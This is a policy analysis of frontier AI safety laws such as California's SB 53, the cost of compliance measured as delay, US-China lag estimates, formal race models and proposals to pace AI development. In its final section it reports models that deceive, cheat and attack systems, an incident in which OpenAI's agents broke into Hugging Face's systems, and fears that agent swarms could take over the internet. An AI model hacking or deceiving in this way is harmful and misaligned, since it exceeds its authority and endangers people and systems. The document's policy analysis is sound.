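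In December 2026, California legislators proposed placing independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). These auditors could examine a model during its development, which would shorten the final check. But they could also question researchers every day, which is the kind of friction Krishnan worries about.

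### Insurance and expiry dates

A law could instead require developers to insure against the harm their models cause. Legislators wouldn't have to choose precautions, because insurers would charge more for riskier models. If a model had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, insuring it would cost at least $1 million a year. A test that halved the chance would save the developer about $500,000 a year, giving it a reason to run any such test that cost less than that.

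Insurers estimate risks from past losses, but AI has caused few large ones so far. An insurer with $10 billion also can't cover a $1 trillion disaster, so its premiums won't reflect most of that risk. Nuclear power has the same problem, and American law requires operators to buy private insurance and share larger losses among themselves, up to a fixed limit on their liability. This keeps the industry insurable, but the limit weakens operators' incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

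An expiry date limits how long a bad rule can do damage, because legislators have to vote to keep the rule. An expiry date also gives developers less reason to build testing systems that take years to pay for themselves. SB 53 takes a milder approach. California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review.

### The British financial sandbox

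A regulatory sandbox lets firms test new products under a regulator's supervision, with some rules adapted or relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first one, for financial technology, in 2015, and 57 jurisdictions now operate at least one.

Firms apply to join, and the FCA chooses those that offer a genuine innovation for British consumers and need its help. Each gets a case officer, who explains the rules that apply and helps with the paperwork. The firm then receives a limited authorisation and tests its product on a restricted number of customers for six months. Afterwards it reports the results and can apply for permanent authorisation. Firms that want to take deposits or underwrite insurance can't take part.

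*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) examined the first five groups of firms, which entered the FCA's sandbox between November 2016 and April 2019. Of 375 applicants, the FCA accepted 118. Excluding large companies and those with incomplete records left 56 firms. The study used the staggered entry dates to compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later. Because the FCA eventually accepted both groups, the comparison avoids much of the difference between accepted and rejected firms.

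Entering the sandbox increased the capital a firm raised over the next two years by about 15%, or $700,000. It also increased a firm's chance of raising any money in a given quarter from about 6% to about 9%. The economists also compared 54 of the firms with 158 similar ones that never entered, and again found an increase in capital of about 15%. About 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating in 2022, compared with 60% of the others. The sandbox firms also obtained more patents after entering.

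The sandbox seems to have reduced uncertainty. It helped small and young firms most, and much of the extra money came from foreign investors and investors new to the firm. These investors know least about a start-up, so a regulator's supervision should reassure them most. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less help with the rules.

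The main weakness is that firms didn't enter at random. A start-up may apply when its product is ready and it is about to look for investors, so it would have raised more money anyway. The economists found that entry dates had little to do with a firm's age or whether it already had revenue, but they couldn't observe how good its product was. Matching doesn't solve this either, because the FCA chose firms for their promising ideas. Comparing firms that narrowly got in with firms that narrowly missed would give better evidence, but the FCA doesn't publish the names of those it rejects.

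Sandbox firms are also said to get authorisation 40% faster than their peers and attract 6.6 times as much investment, but neither figure comes from Cornelli and colleagues. If the sandbox itself raises investment by about 15%, firms that attract 6.6 times as much as their peers would have attracted about 5.7 times as much without it, so nearly all of the gap would come from which firms the FCA chose.

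The 40% figure also needs caution. The FCA requires well-developed testing plans, so it selects firms that are likely to be good at paperwork. The figure could also leave out time spent in the sandbox. Suppose authorisation normally took ten months, and a sandbox firm spent six months testing and then only six getting authorised. The whole process would take twelve months, although the firm would have had some customers during the test.

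Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found evidence that the British sandbox also benefited firms outside it, which makes it less likely that a 15% gain for the firms that enter comes entirely at their competitors' expense.

The sandbox is good evidence that a regulator can help small firms by explaining its rules early. It is much weaker evidence that this would help frontier AI developers, who have little trouble getting investors' attention. The sandbox's safety method, limiting the number of customers in a test, is also harder to apply to AI. A payment app with 500 customers can harm only about 500 people, but a dangerous AI model can do great damage if even one user is malicious or if somebody steals it during the test.

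### What California, New York and Illinois require

SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report about each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time they release it.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. The framework explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons for the change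 within 30 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. CSIS's comparison shows where they differ.

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must say whether it used one | Same as California | Required |
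| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Report an imminent threat to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

These differences probably cause little extra delay. A developer can build one reporting procedure around New York's 72-hour deadline and use it in every state. Illinois's audit requires new work, but the developer could also use it to reassure customers and officials elsewhere.

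### What the first year of SB 53 shows

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. As of early December, about eleven months later, nobody appears to have published a measurement of the hours or money developers spent complying with it.

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), notes that AI made striking advances in areas from mathematics to coding in the year after SB 53 passed. Companies covered by the law made many of them. This is some evidence that the law did not seriously hold those companies back, even allowing for work they had begun earlier.

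But this can't show whether SB 53 slowed development slightly or not at all. If the law delayed a model's release from 1 June to 8 June, nobody outside the company would notice. There is also no good comparison group, because SB 53 covers most of the leading American developers, and Chinese developers differ from them in too many other ways, including their access to chips.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, is fairly positive about the law. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This judgement concerns the law's design and doesn't establish how much time companies lost.

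The burden could also change as California implements the law. Singer and colleagues describe several choices that will shape it, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. A two-page framework and a 200-page one might both satisfy the same statutory requirement, but the longer one would take much more work.

The effect on safety is just as uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, concluded that it was too early to assess in detail how the new transparency laws would affect companies' risk management or actual harm.

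### Cheap because they change little

Critics of light rules argue that such rules barely slow developers down because they require what developers already do. If so, a law like SB 53 may also add almost no safety.

CSIS found that the American bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding ones failed. California's legislature accepted in the findings of its law, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that OpenAI had promised to publish the scope of its tests and its reasons for releasing major models.

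When developers already do what a law requires, the law adds less cost and less safety. Suppose publishing a framework costs each of ten developers $1 million a year and eight already do it. A law requiring all ten to publish adds $2 million a year in costs, not $10 million, but it also adds the safety benefit from only two developers. The law may still be worthwhile, but because it adds so little safety, it is weak evidence against the low-drag premise.

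Existing practice also has large gaps. Only three of the seven companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, cited by CSIS, reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological or cyber-terrorism. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law falls far short of protecting the public from catastrophic risks.

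Supporters reply that a company can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes this case for SB 53, which turns voluntary commitments into duties that the state can enforce. The risk grows with the number of companies and years. If each of five developers had a 10% chance each year of dropping an important test, there would be about a 79% chance that at least one would do so within three years. A law that prevented this would be valuable even if it changed nothing at first.

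Some evidence supports this worry. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety report on it until about three weeks later. SB 53 requires such a report by the time of release, although a company might argue that an experimental version doesn't count. Developers can also change their promises without telling anyone, a practice that *Silent Revision* (2026) set out to measure.

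SB 53 makes backsliding more visible but doesn't forbid it. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason. It can also write exceptions into the framework in advance. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its framework that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that used such an exception could weaken its precautions and still comply with its framework. Companies may even promise less in their frameworks because they have to comply with them.

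The other reply is that light rules produce evidence for better ones. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma: governments that act early may lock in bad policies, but those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. Reports from developers could help legislators decide which stricter rules are worth their cost. This is a good reason to require information, but only if the state has people who can read and check the reports, since California could otherwise collect hundreds of documents and learn very little.

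### Whether light rules grow

If light rules exist partly to prepare for later ones, opponents have reason to fear that the burden will increase. On 7 December 2026, a little over fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53, California legislators introduced AB 1 to strengthen it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, writes that AB 1 would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". Legislators also introduced SB 27 that day, which could limit how much computing power companies use for AI research, and SB 11, which would impose a moratorium. Illinois had already gone beyond California by requiring audits.

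These are proposals, and earlier ones became much less demanding before they passed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Their work preceded SB 53 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025), which dropped the shutdown requirement. Legislators added mandatory audits to the bill in July 2025 and then removed them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. New York's bill lost its audits and whistleblower protections.

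Laws can also shrink after they pass. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, and Congress may still override state laws on AI development. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin discusses how Idaho, Virginia and British Columbia cut back their rules. McLaughlin chose these exceptions because they worked, but they show that regulation doesn't inevitably grow.

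It is also hard to know whether a light law leads to a heavier one. Mowshowitz thinks events have made stricter rules acceptable, and a lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) points to falling public trust and a series of serious incidents with AI agents. Legislators might have responded to those incidents in the same way without SB 53. An existing law can even help opponents of stricter rules, who can say the state has already dealt with the problem.

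Psychologists have studied a similar effect in individuals, who may be more likely to agree to a large request after agreeing to a small one. In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined fifteen years of these experiments and found mixed results, some of them in the opposite direction. Legislatures may behave differently from individuals, so this is only weak evidence against the objection.

The chance that a light rule leads to a stricter one can matter more than the delay the light rule causes directly. Suppose a light rule slows development by 0.1% and raises the chance of a stricter rule later from 30% to 50%, and the stricter rule would slow development by 5%. The extra 20 percentage points add an expected slowdown of 1%, ten times the direct effect. If the light rule doesn't affect the chance of later rules, only the 0.1% counts.

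Supporters who defend SB 53 because it prepares for stronger rules should count some of the delay those rules would cause, along with the safety they would provide. Singer and colleagues openly write that SB 53 should not be the last step.

### Estimating a rule's drag in advance

A legislator can estimate much of a rule's likely drag from its text. The table applies a set of questions to one SB 53 duty, the transparency report that a developer must publish by the time it releases a model.

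| Question | SB 53's transparency report |
|---|---|
| Who has to comply? | Only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| How much of the work is new? | Little for the largest developers, which mostly publish such reports already |
| Must the work finish before another step can begin? | Yes, before release, but not before training the next model |
| Does anyone have to approve it? | No, so there is no queue |
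| Does it need people or computers that the next model needs? | Some researchers' time, especially if they have to explain or repeat tests |
| How often does it recur? | With every new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Is it clear what complies? | Mostly, though developers may disagree about "substantially modified" |
| How could it grow? | Legislators could require more detail or an auditor's approval |
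| What safety does it add? | Outsiders can examine the developer's account, but can't stop the release |

The answers suggest that the burden is small. As a rough example, a developer with 1,000 researchers might release six models a year. If four researchers spend two weeks on each report, they use 48 weeks of work a year. The whole research staff works about 48,000 weeks, so the reports directly take up 0.1% of its time. If meetings and interruptions multiply that by ten, the share is 1%. The reports need not delay releases if other staff finish the product while the researchers write.

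Requiring an auditor to approve the report would change the estimate. If the auditor needed three weeks and could start only when the model was finished, each release could be up to three weeks late.

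## Whether a small slowdown loses a race

A rule can slow a developer down without ending its lead. A company that loses three weeks is still ahead if its nearest rival is six months behind. But compliance costs are usually given in dollars, so comparing them with a lead requires converting them into months of delay.

### Turning a cost into time

Suppose the computing power, or compute, that a developer can afford for its largest training run grows by a factor of *g* each year, and a rule adds a share *c* to the cost of training. On the same budget, the developer can afford a run only 1/(1 + *c*) as large as before. It then has to wait until growth makes up the difference:

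time lost = ln(1 + *c*) / ln(*g*) years

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, so *g* is 10 if tenfold growth takes one year and about 3.2 if it takes two.

| Rise in training cost | Time lost if tenfold growth takes one year | Time lost if it takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 days | 3.2 days |
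| 2% | 3 days | 6 days |
| 10% | 15 days | 30 days |
| 100% | 110 days | 220 days |

Alexander estimates the cost at 1–2%, and the 10% figure allows for his estimate being ten times too low. He also imagines ten separate measures that each add 10%. Together they would double the cost of training and cause a delay of four to seven months, which he agrees could change the outcome of a close race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a 2% increase in cost causes a delay of 5 days, and a 10% increase causes a delay of 25.

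The formula assumes a fixed budget. A company that can raise another 2% from its investors and get the extra chips loses no time.

It also assumes that progress depends only on compute, although better training methods matter too. Abiri cites figures that put the cost of training a model as capable as GPT-3 at $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. If savings like these come on top of growing compute, developers make up a shortfall faster than the table suggests.

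The most doubtful assumption is that the rule slows a developer only by raising training costs. A 2% rise in those costs leaves the developer three to six days behind, and that delay stays the same from year to year as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate. But if Krishnan is right that compliance slows everybody's work, the delay grows every year. A rule that slowed research by 5% would put the developer another 18 days behind each year.

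### How far behind the rivals are

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) has compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with the most advanced models. Other estimates compare closed models, available only through the developer's own service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so these estimates are a rough guide to the gap between the US and China. *Open-weight models* lists the findings of the research group Epoch AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the British AI Security Institute's (AISI) results for hacking and related skills.

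| Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, overall (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier (CAISI) | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, overall (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

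*How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 8–10 months on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, but at only 4–6 months on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figures may be more accurate.

Some reports measure the gap in scores. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October and called that the lowest on record. This must be a different measure from Abiri's, which had already fallen lower. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024, the gap also fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on MATH, a mathematics test.

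Abiri's figures are now history, and they were never a good measure of time. Scores converge when two models both approach full marks, even if one is still much better at harder work. His series also stops at an unusual moment, because the gap between open and closed models was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, according to *How far behind are open models?*

If American developers have ten times as much compute, Alexander's conversion implies that Chinese models should be 12 to 24 months behind, but the measured lags are only 3 to 10 months. Compute may add less to the lead than he thinks, or Chinese developers may make up for the shortage by copying and by using their chips better. Either way, a compliance cost would probably shorten the American lead by less than the first table suggests. If ten times the compute gives a lead of only six months, a 2% cost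 shortens it by less than two days and a 10% cost by about a week.

### Short leads and durable leads

Abiri argues that a lead in AI doesn't last, so a country that gives up safety for speed accepts permanent risks for a temporary benefit. Rivals catch up, he says, because developers publish much of their research and release many models openly, the cost of matching an older model falls quickly, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. In 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had studied in China as undergraduates.

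This is a good argument that no single model stays ahead for long, but American developers have usually released a better model by the time rivals match their previous one. A constant four-month lead is short but durable, and the estimates since October 2025 look more like that than like a disappearing lead.

Short leads weaken the case for repealing a modest rule. If the rule adds 2% to training costs, repealing it would save the developer three to six days, and a few months later rivals would match whatever it built in that time.

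However, a short lead is easier to lose. A 30-day delay uses up 4% of a two-year lead but 25% of a four-month one. Higher training costs alone are unlikely to erase a four-month lead, because a rule would have to raise them by 47% to 115% to do so. But a rule that made developers wait four months for permission to train could erase that lead without costing them much money.

Abiri also concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if one year of superiority were decisive, for instance because it let a country secure its infrastructure or make breakthroughs in defence. So to refute the Regulation Sacrifice, he needs both his evidence on short leads and his claim that racing without safeguards makes a country less secure, even while it is ahead.

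### Compliance costs beside chip exports

Alexander thinks that people who worry about the American lead should pay far more attention to chips. He uses the Institute for Progress's projections of how much compute the United States and China would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If the United States also let companies sell advanced chips to China, the ratio would fall to about 2, or to 1.7 in his most pessimistic figure. The table converts these changes into time at his rate of one to two years for each factor of ten in compute.

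| Change | American advantage in compute | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | From 10 to 9.8 times | 3–6 days |
| Safety rules add 10% | From 10 to 9.1 times | 15–30 days |
| Smuggling continues | From 31 to 10 times | 6–12 months |
| The US allows chip exports | From 10 to 2 times | 8–17 months |
| Alexander's gloomiest figure | From 30 to 1.7 times | 15–30 months |

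The figures in months are too high for a single-year forecast, because the chip projections count only new compute, not what a country already has. The doubts about Alexander's conversion apply to them too. But the conversion affects every row equally, so the relative sizes don't depend on it. Cutting the advantage from 10 to 2 loses about 80 times as many months as a 2% cost, and about 17 times as many as a 10% cost.

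This comparison shows what matters most to the race, but a government can restrict chip sales and reject safety rules at the same time, and a large loss from chip sales is no reason to ignore a small one from safety rules. The comparison is a stronger objection to people who oppose safety rules because of China but support selling chips to China. Alexander names David Sacks as an example.

Supporters of chip sales reply that American chips discourage China from developing its own. Alexander expects China to buy the chips and develop its own anyway. Abiri doubts export controls for a different reason. He argues that scarcity pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient. He cites DeepSeek, which reportedly spent $6 million on training a model comparable to one that cost an American rival about $100 million, though he adds that its full development cost was probably much higher. Alexander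 denies that Chinese models use compute more efficiently. He also points out that, if scarcity were good for developers, America should want much stricter safety rules to make its own chips scarcer, a conclusion that hardly anyone who makes the scarcity argument accepts.

### When a few days could matter

*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an older Astral Codex Ten post by Alexander, argues that electricity, cars and computers made some inventors and companies rich, but every developed country ended up with them and the balance of power hardly changed. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, since a country two years behind has somewhat worse AI rather than none.

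A delay of a few days matters more if two competitors are nearly level and the first to arrive wins a prize that the other can't share. How much more depends on how strictly the prize goes to the first. In Gan's model of companies competing for commercial leadership, each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08. Gan chose that figure to make the model's companies race at an assumed speed, so it isn't evidence about real markets. In the model, a six-day delay lowers a company's chance of beating a level rival from 50% to 49.6%, and a 30-day delay lowers it to about 48%. If the first to arrive took everything and both arrival dates were certain, a company level with its rival would lose the whole prize through a one-day delay.

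The remaining case is AI that speeds up its own development. The same lead in time can then produce a much larger lead in ability. If AI's abilities doubled every year, a country one month ahead would have AI about 6% more capable than its rival's. If they doubled every week, a one-month lead would make its AI about 20 times as capable.

Even then, a modest loss of compute may do little harm. Gan models a period of 18 months in which AI goes from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. In this model, 2% less compute for research would lengthen the period by about three days, and 10% less by about 18 days, close to what the simple formula gives. A fixed waiting period is more worrying because progress accelerates. The second half of the advance takes only about three months, so a month's wait near the end loses much more progress than one at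 the beginning.

The first country to reach this stage also may not win for good. A reader of Strange Loop Canon argued that a developer a million times ahead in ability might still be only a few months ahead in time. A rival that reached the same stage later but improved faster could overtake it, unless the leader used its advantage to block others, for example by buying up the chips.

### Krishnan's decision tree

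Krishnan, writing in Strange Loop Canon, arranges these possibilities as a tree. He first asks whether AI will improve itself, so that whoever reaches superintelligence first wins everything, or whether progress will be gradual.

| Kind of race | Further condition | Effect of safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI, close race with China | The rules slow developers meaningfully | Disaster |
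| Self-improving AI, close race with China | The rules add a small overhead | Little harm |
| Self-improving AI, durable American lead | Better models matter more than wider use | There is time for safety, and a six-month delay might be fine |
| Self-improving AI, durable American lead | Wider use matters more | The rules might not matter |
| Gradual progress, better models win | The tenfold compute advantage lasts | The rules are practically free |
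| Gradual progress, better models win | China can catch up | A small but real drag |
| Gradual progress, better applications win | The rules slow adoption | Serious obstruction |
| Gradual progress, better applications win | The rules affect only the models | Little harm |

The tree helps explain how two people can agree on how much a rule would delay development and still disagree about the rule. But it includes only two kinds of lead, close and durable, and the measured lead is in between. A six-month delay might be fine for a country two years ahead, but it could erase a lead of four to eight months. A delay of three to six days would barely affect either lead.

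Krishnan gives little weight to AI that improves itself without human help. If progress is gradual, he thinks losing the race would leave America in a position like Europe's, which he considers bad but bearable. If AI becomes godlike, he writes, "losing is forever". He also doubts Alexander's view that China is content to follow and concentrate on applications. The head of DeepSeek has said he believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese government has often moved money quickly into technologies it considered strategic, so China's present strategy is a weak reason to expect America's lead to last.

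The tree leaves out how hard it is to keep advanced AI under control, although Krishnan lists this among the things that matter. This difficulty matters most on the branch where he expects safety rules to do the most harm. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that if AI went from roughly human ability to vast superiority overnight, nobody would have time to correct its faults. Developers may therefore need an extra month most when a month's delay would do the most harm.

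### Rivals who follow the same rule, or copy

Regulation shortens a lead only by the difference between the two sides' delays. If a rule delays American developers by 30 days and a similar Chinese rule delays their rivals by 20, the American lead shrinks by 10 days. China already reviews models before their public release, so assuming that Chinese developers face no regulation exaggerates the disadvantage of an American law. A law that covers every company selling in a market also applies to foreign companies that sell there, but not to those that sell only elsewhere.

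A delay also shrinks the lead less if the rival copies the leader. If a rival made all its progress by imitating American models, delaying the leader would delay the rival equally and leave the lead unchanged. If half the leader's delay passed on to the rival, a 30-day delay would shrink the lead by 15 days.

Chinese developers probably progress both by copying American models and through their own work. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on the output of American models, a practice called distillation, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*. But analysts also attribute Chinese progress to the companies' own gains in efficiency. The more Chinese progress depends on copying, the less a slowdown in America would help China catch up.

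Some rules could lengthen the lead by making copying harder. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that a crackdown on distillation, along with export controls, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If this projection proved right, the extra months would far outweigh the days lost to a 2% compliance cost.

### What formal models of races assume

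Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of such races. Most of these models assume that safety slows development, so they can show how people would behave if it did, but not whether it does.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The teams' enmity *e* ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

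If nobody knows how capable any team is, each team weighs two effects of cutting safety slightly. Its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But its AI also becomes more dangerous, which matters in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises it to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety.

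In this model, *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Teams choose safety without a law when *μ* is large, because safety then reduces their chance of winning only a little. When *μ* is small, they need a rule that binds them all. If every team had to choose full safety, the most capable one would still win, because every score would fall by the same amount.

The race is more dangerous when the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by *e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% chance of disaster, and one that is 0.1 ahead accepts 90%. A rule that slows only the leader could therefore do harm even if the leader still wins, because the leader takes more risk when its lead is narrower.

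*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models races of different lengths. A developer that ignores safety works *s* times as fast as a careful one but has a probability *p* of a setback that destroys its gains. In a short race for a large prize, careless developers collect the prize *s* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. All developers are better off being careful when (1 − *p*) × *s* is less than 1, or equivalently when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But developers imitate whoever is doing well, and careful behaviour spreads by itself only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

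If carelessness makes development 50% faster, regulation helps when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range developers are careful anyway, and below it a rule makes them worse off. If carelessness makes development only 2% faster, the range is about 2% to 67%. So regulation is worthwhile over a wider range of risks when safety slows development only slightly.

In long races, careful developers tend to do better without regulation, and Han and colleagues find that some risk-taking should even be encouraged. But they measure welfare by the developers' average gains. A disaster that mainly hurt other people would justify regulation at lower risks than their thresholds suggest.

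Abiri relies on another model, from *Balancing the tradeoff between regulation and innovation for artificial intelligence* (Chan, Papyshev and Yarime, 2024). In the model, strict regulation is best for consumers when foreign competition is high, so Abiri suggests that rivalry with China may favour regulation. He doesn't mention that strict regulation is also best when foreign competition is low, and that light regulation is best when it is intermediate.

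The reasoning behind the result also fits his purpose poorly. When foreign competition is high, consumers can rely on good foreign products, so a loss of domestic innovation hurts them less. That doesn't help a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead. Chan and colleagues say that minimal regulation can make sense for a government that puts innovation or its own producers' profits first, which is close to what supporters of the Regulation Sacrifice want.

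Gan's model, published in November 2026, explains why companies might race even when they would all prefer to go slower. Three companies each decide how much of their compute to use for making AI more capable. Faster work raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all of them, but each company counts only a third of the risk it adds. A company that arrives earlier also has a better chance of commercial leadership.

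Given these incentives, a company in the race accepts a month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative risk, as Gan measures it, by at least 8.3 percentage points. If one rule bound all three companies, they would accept the delay for a cut of 0.25 percentage points. Most of the difference comes from the contest for leadership. In this example, the companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while the pace that would serve their joint interests takes 69 months with a 6% chance.

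Those numbers depend on assumptions, including the 75% figure. When Gan lowers it to 25%, a racing company's threshold falls to 1.7 points, and the contest explains less of the race.

If only one company slows to the joint pace, its two rivals cut the share of compute they spend on research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under a rule that binds everyone. The rivals barely react to a very small slowdown, so in this model a light rule on one company doesn't provoke them to speed up or persuade them to be careful.

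Gan also finds that requiring safety work needn't slow the race. If every company has to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the companies raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and by Gan's equations they finish in about 16 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 54%. This would be a counterexample to the low-drag premise, but the companies get the extra compute by serving customers less, and the model leaves out revenue from customers during the race. Real developers need that revenue to buy their next chips.

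## Laws meant to slow AI development

Most people who defend safety rules promise that the rules will cause little delay, but a smaller group wants them to slow AI development. This group thinks AI is advancing faster than anyone can learn to control it, so a law that didn't slow developers would fail in its main purpose. Their aim, which they call pacing, is to deliberately limit how fast AI capabilities advance.

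Supporters of pacing laws agree with half of the low-drag premise. They expect these laws to slow development a great deal, but they think the extra time is worth more than the speed, so they don't accept that safety must give way. The trade-off between safety and speed is real for this kind of law, which limits Abiri's claim that it is largely illusory. But this doesn't support the premise, because pacing laws slow developers by design and so provide no evidence about whether a law requiring test records would slow them too.

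A forecast that a law would delay AI by only a few days would reassure someone defending SB 53 but disappoint a supporter of pacing, who wants the law to slow development.

### From an open letter to a bill

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development, but left open when those tools should be used (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

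Lifland and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a slowdown, suggested four ways for the government to bring one about. It could order a temporary pause, make companies devote most of their compute to serving customers and doing published safety research, or forbid them to use models less than about nine months old for AI research. The most ambitious option was for outside assessors to enforce a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month.

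In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

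When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so there is far more to study. He believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, limits that companies in democratic countries agree on, and agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

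He expects coordinated pacing to preserve the American lead over China. That depends heavily on the last step, because an American delay of a year or two would be longer than the lead.

In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic would start training its next model six weeks late, and that for 14 days after training a new frontier model it would not use that model for research on improving later ones. He recommended that the law require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. He also wanted any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

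One week later, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in California. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes it as a bill to slow AI's advance with "speed limits". Mowshowitz agrees that it could seriously slow progress and adds, "That's the point." He endorses the bill, but says he would not have supported such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively.

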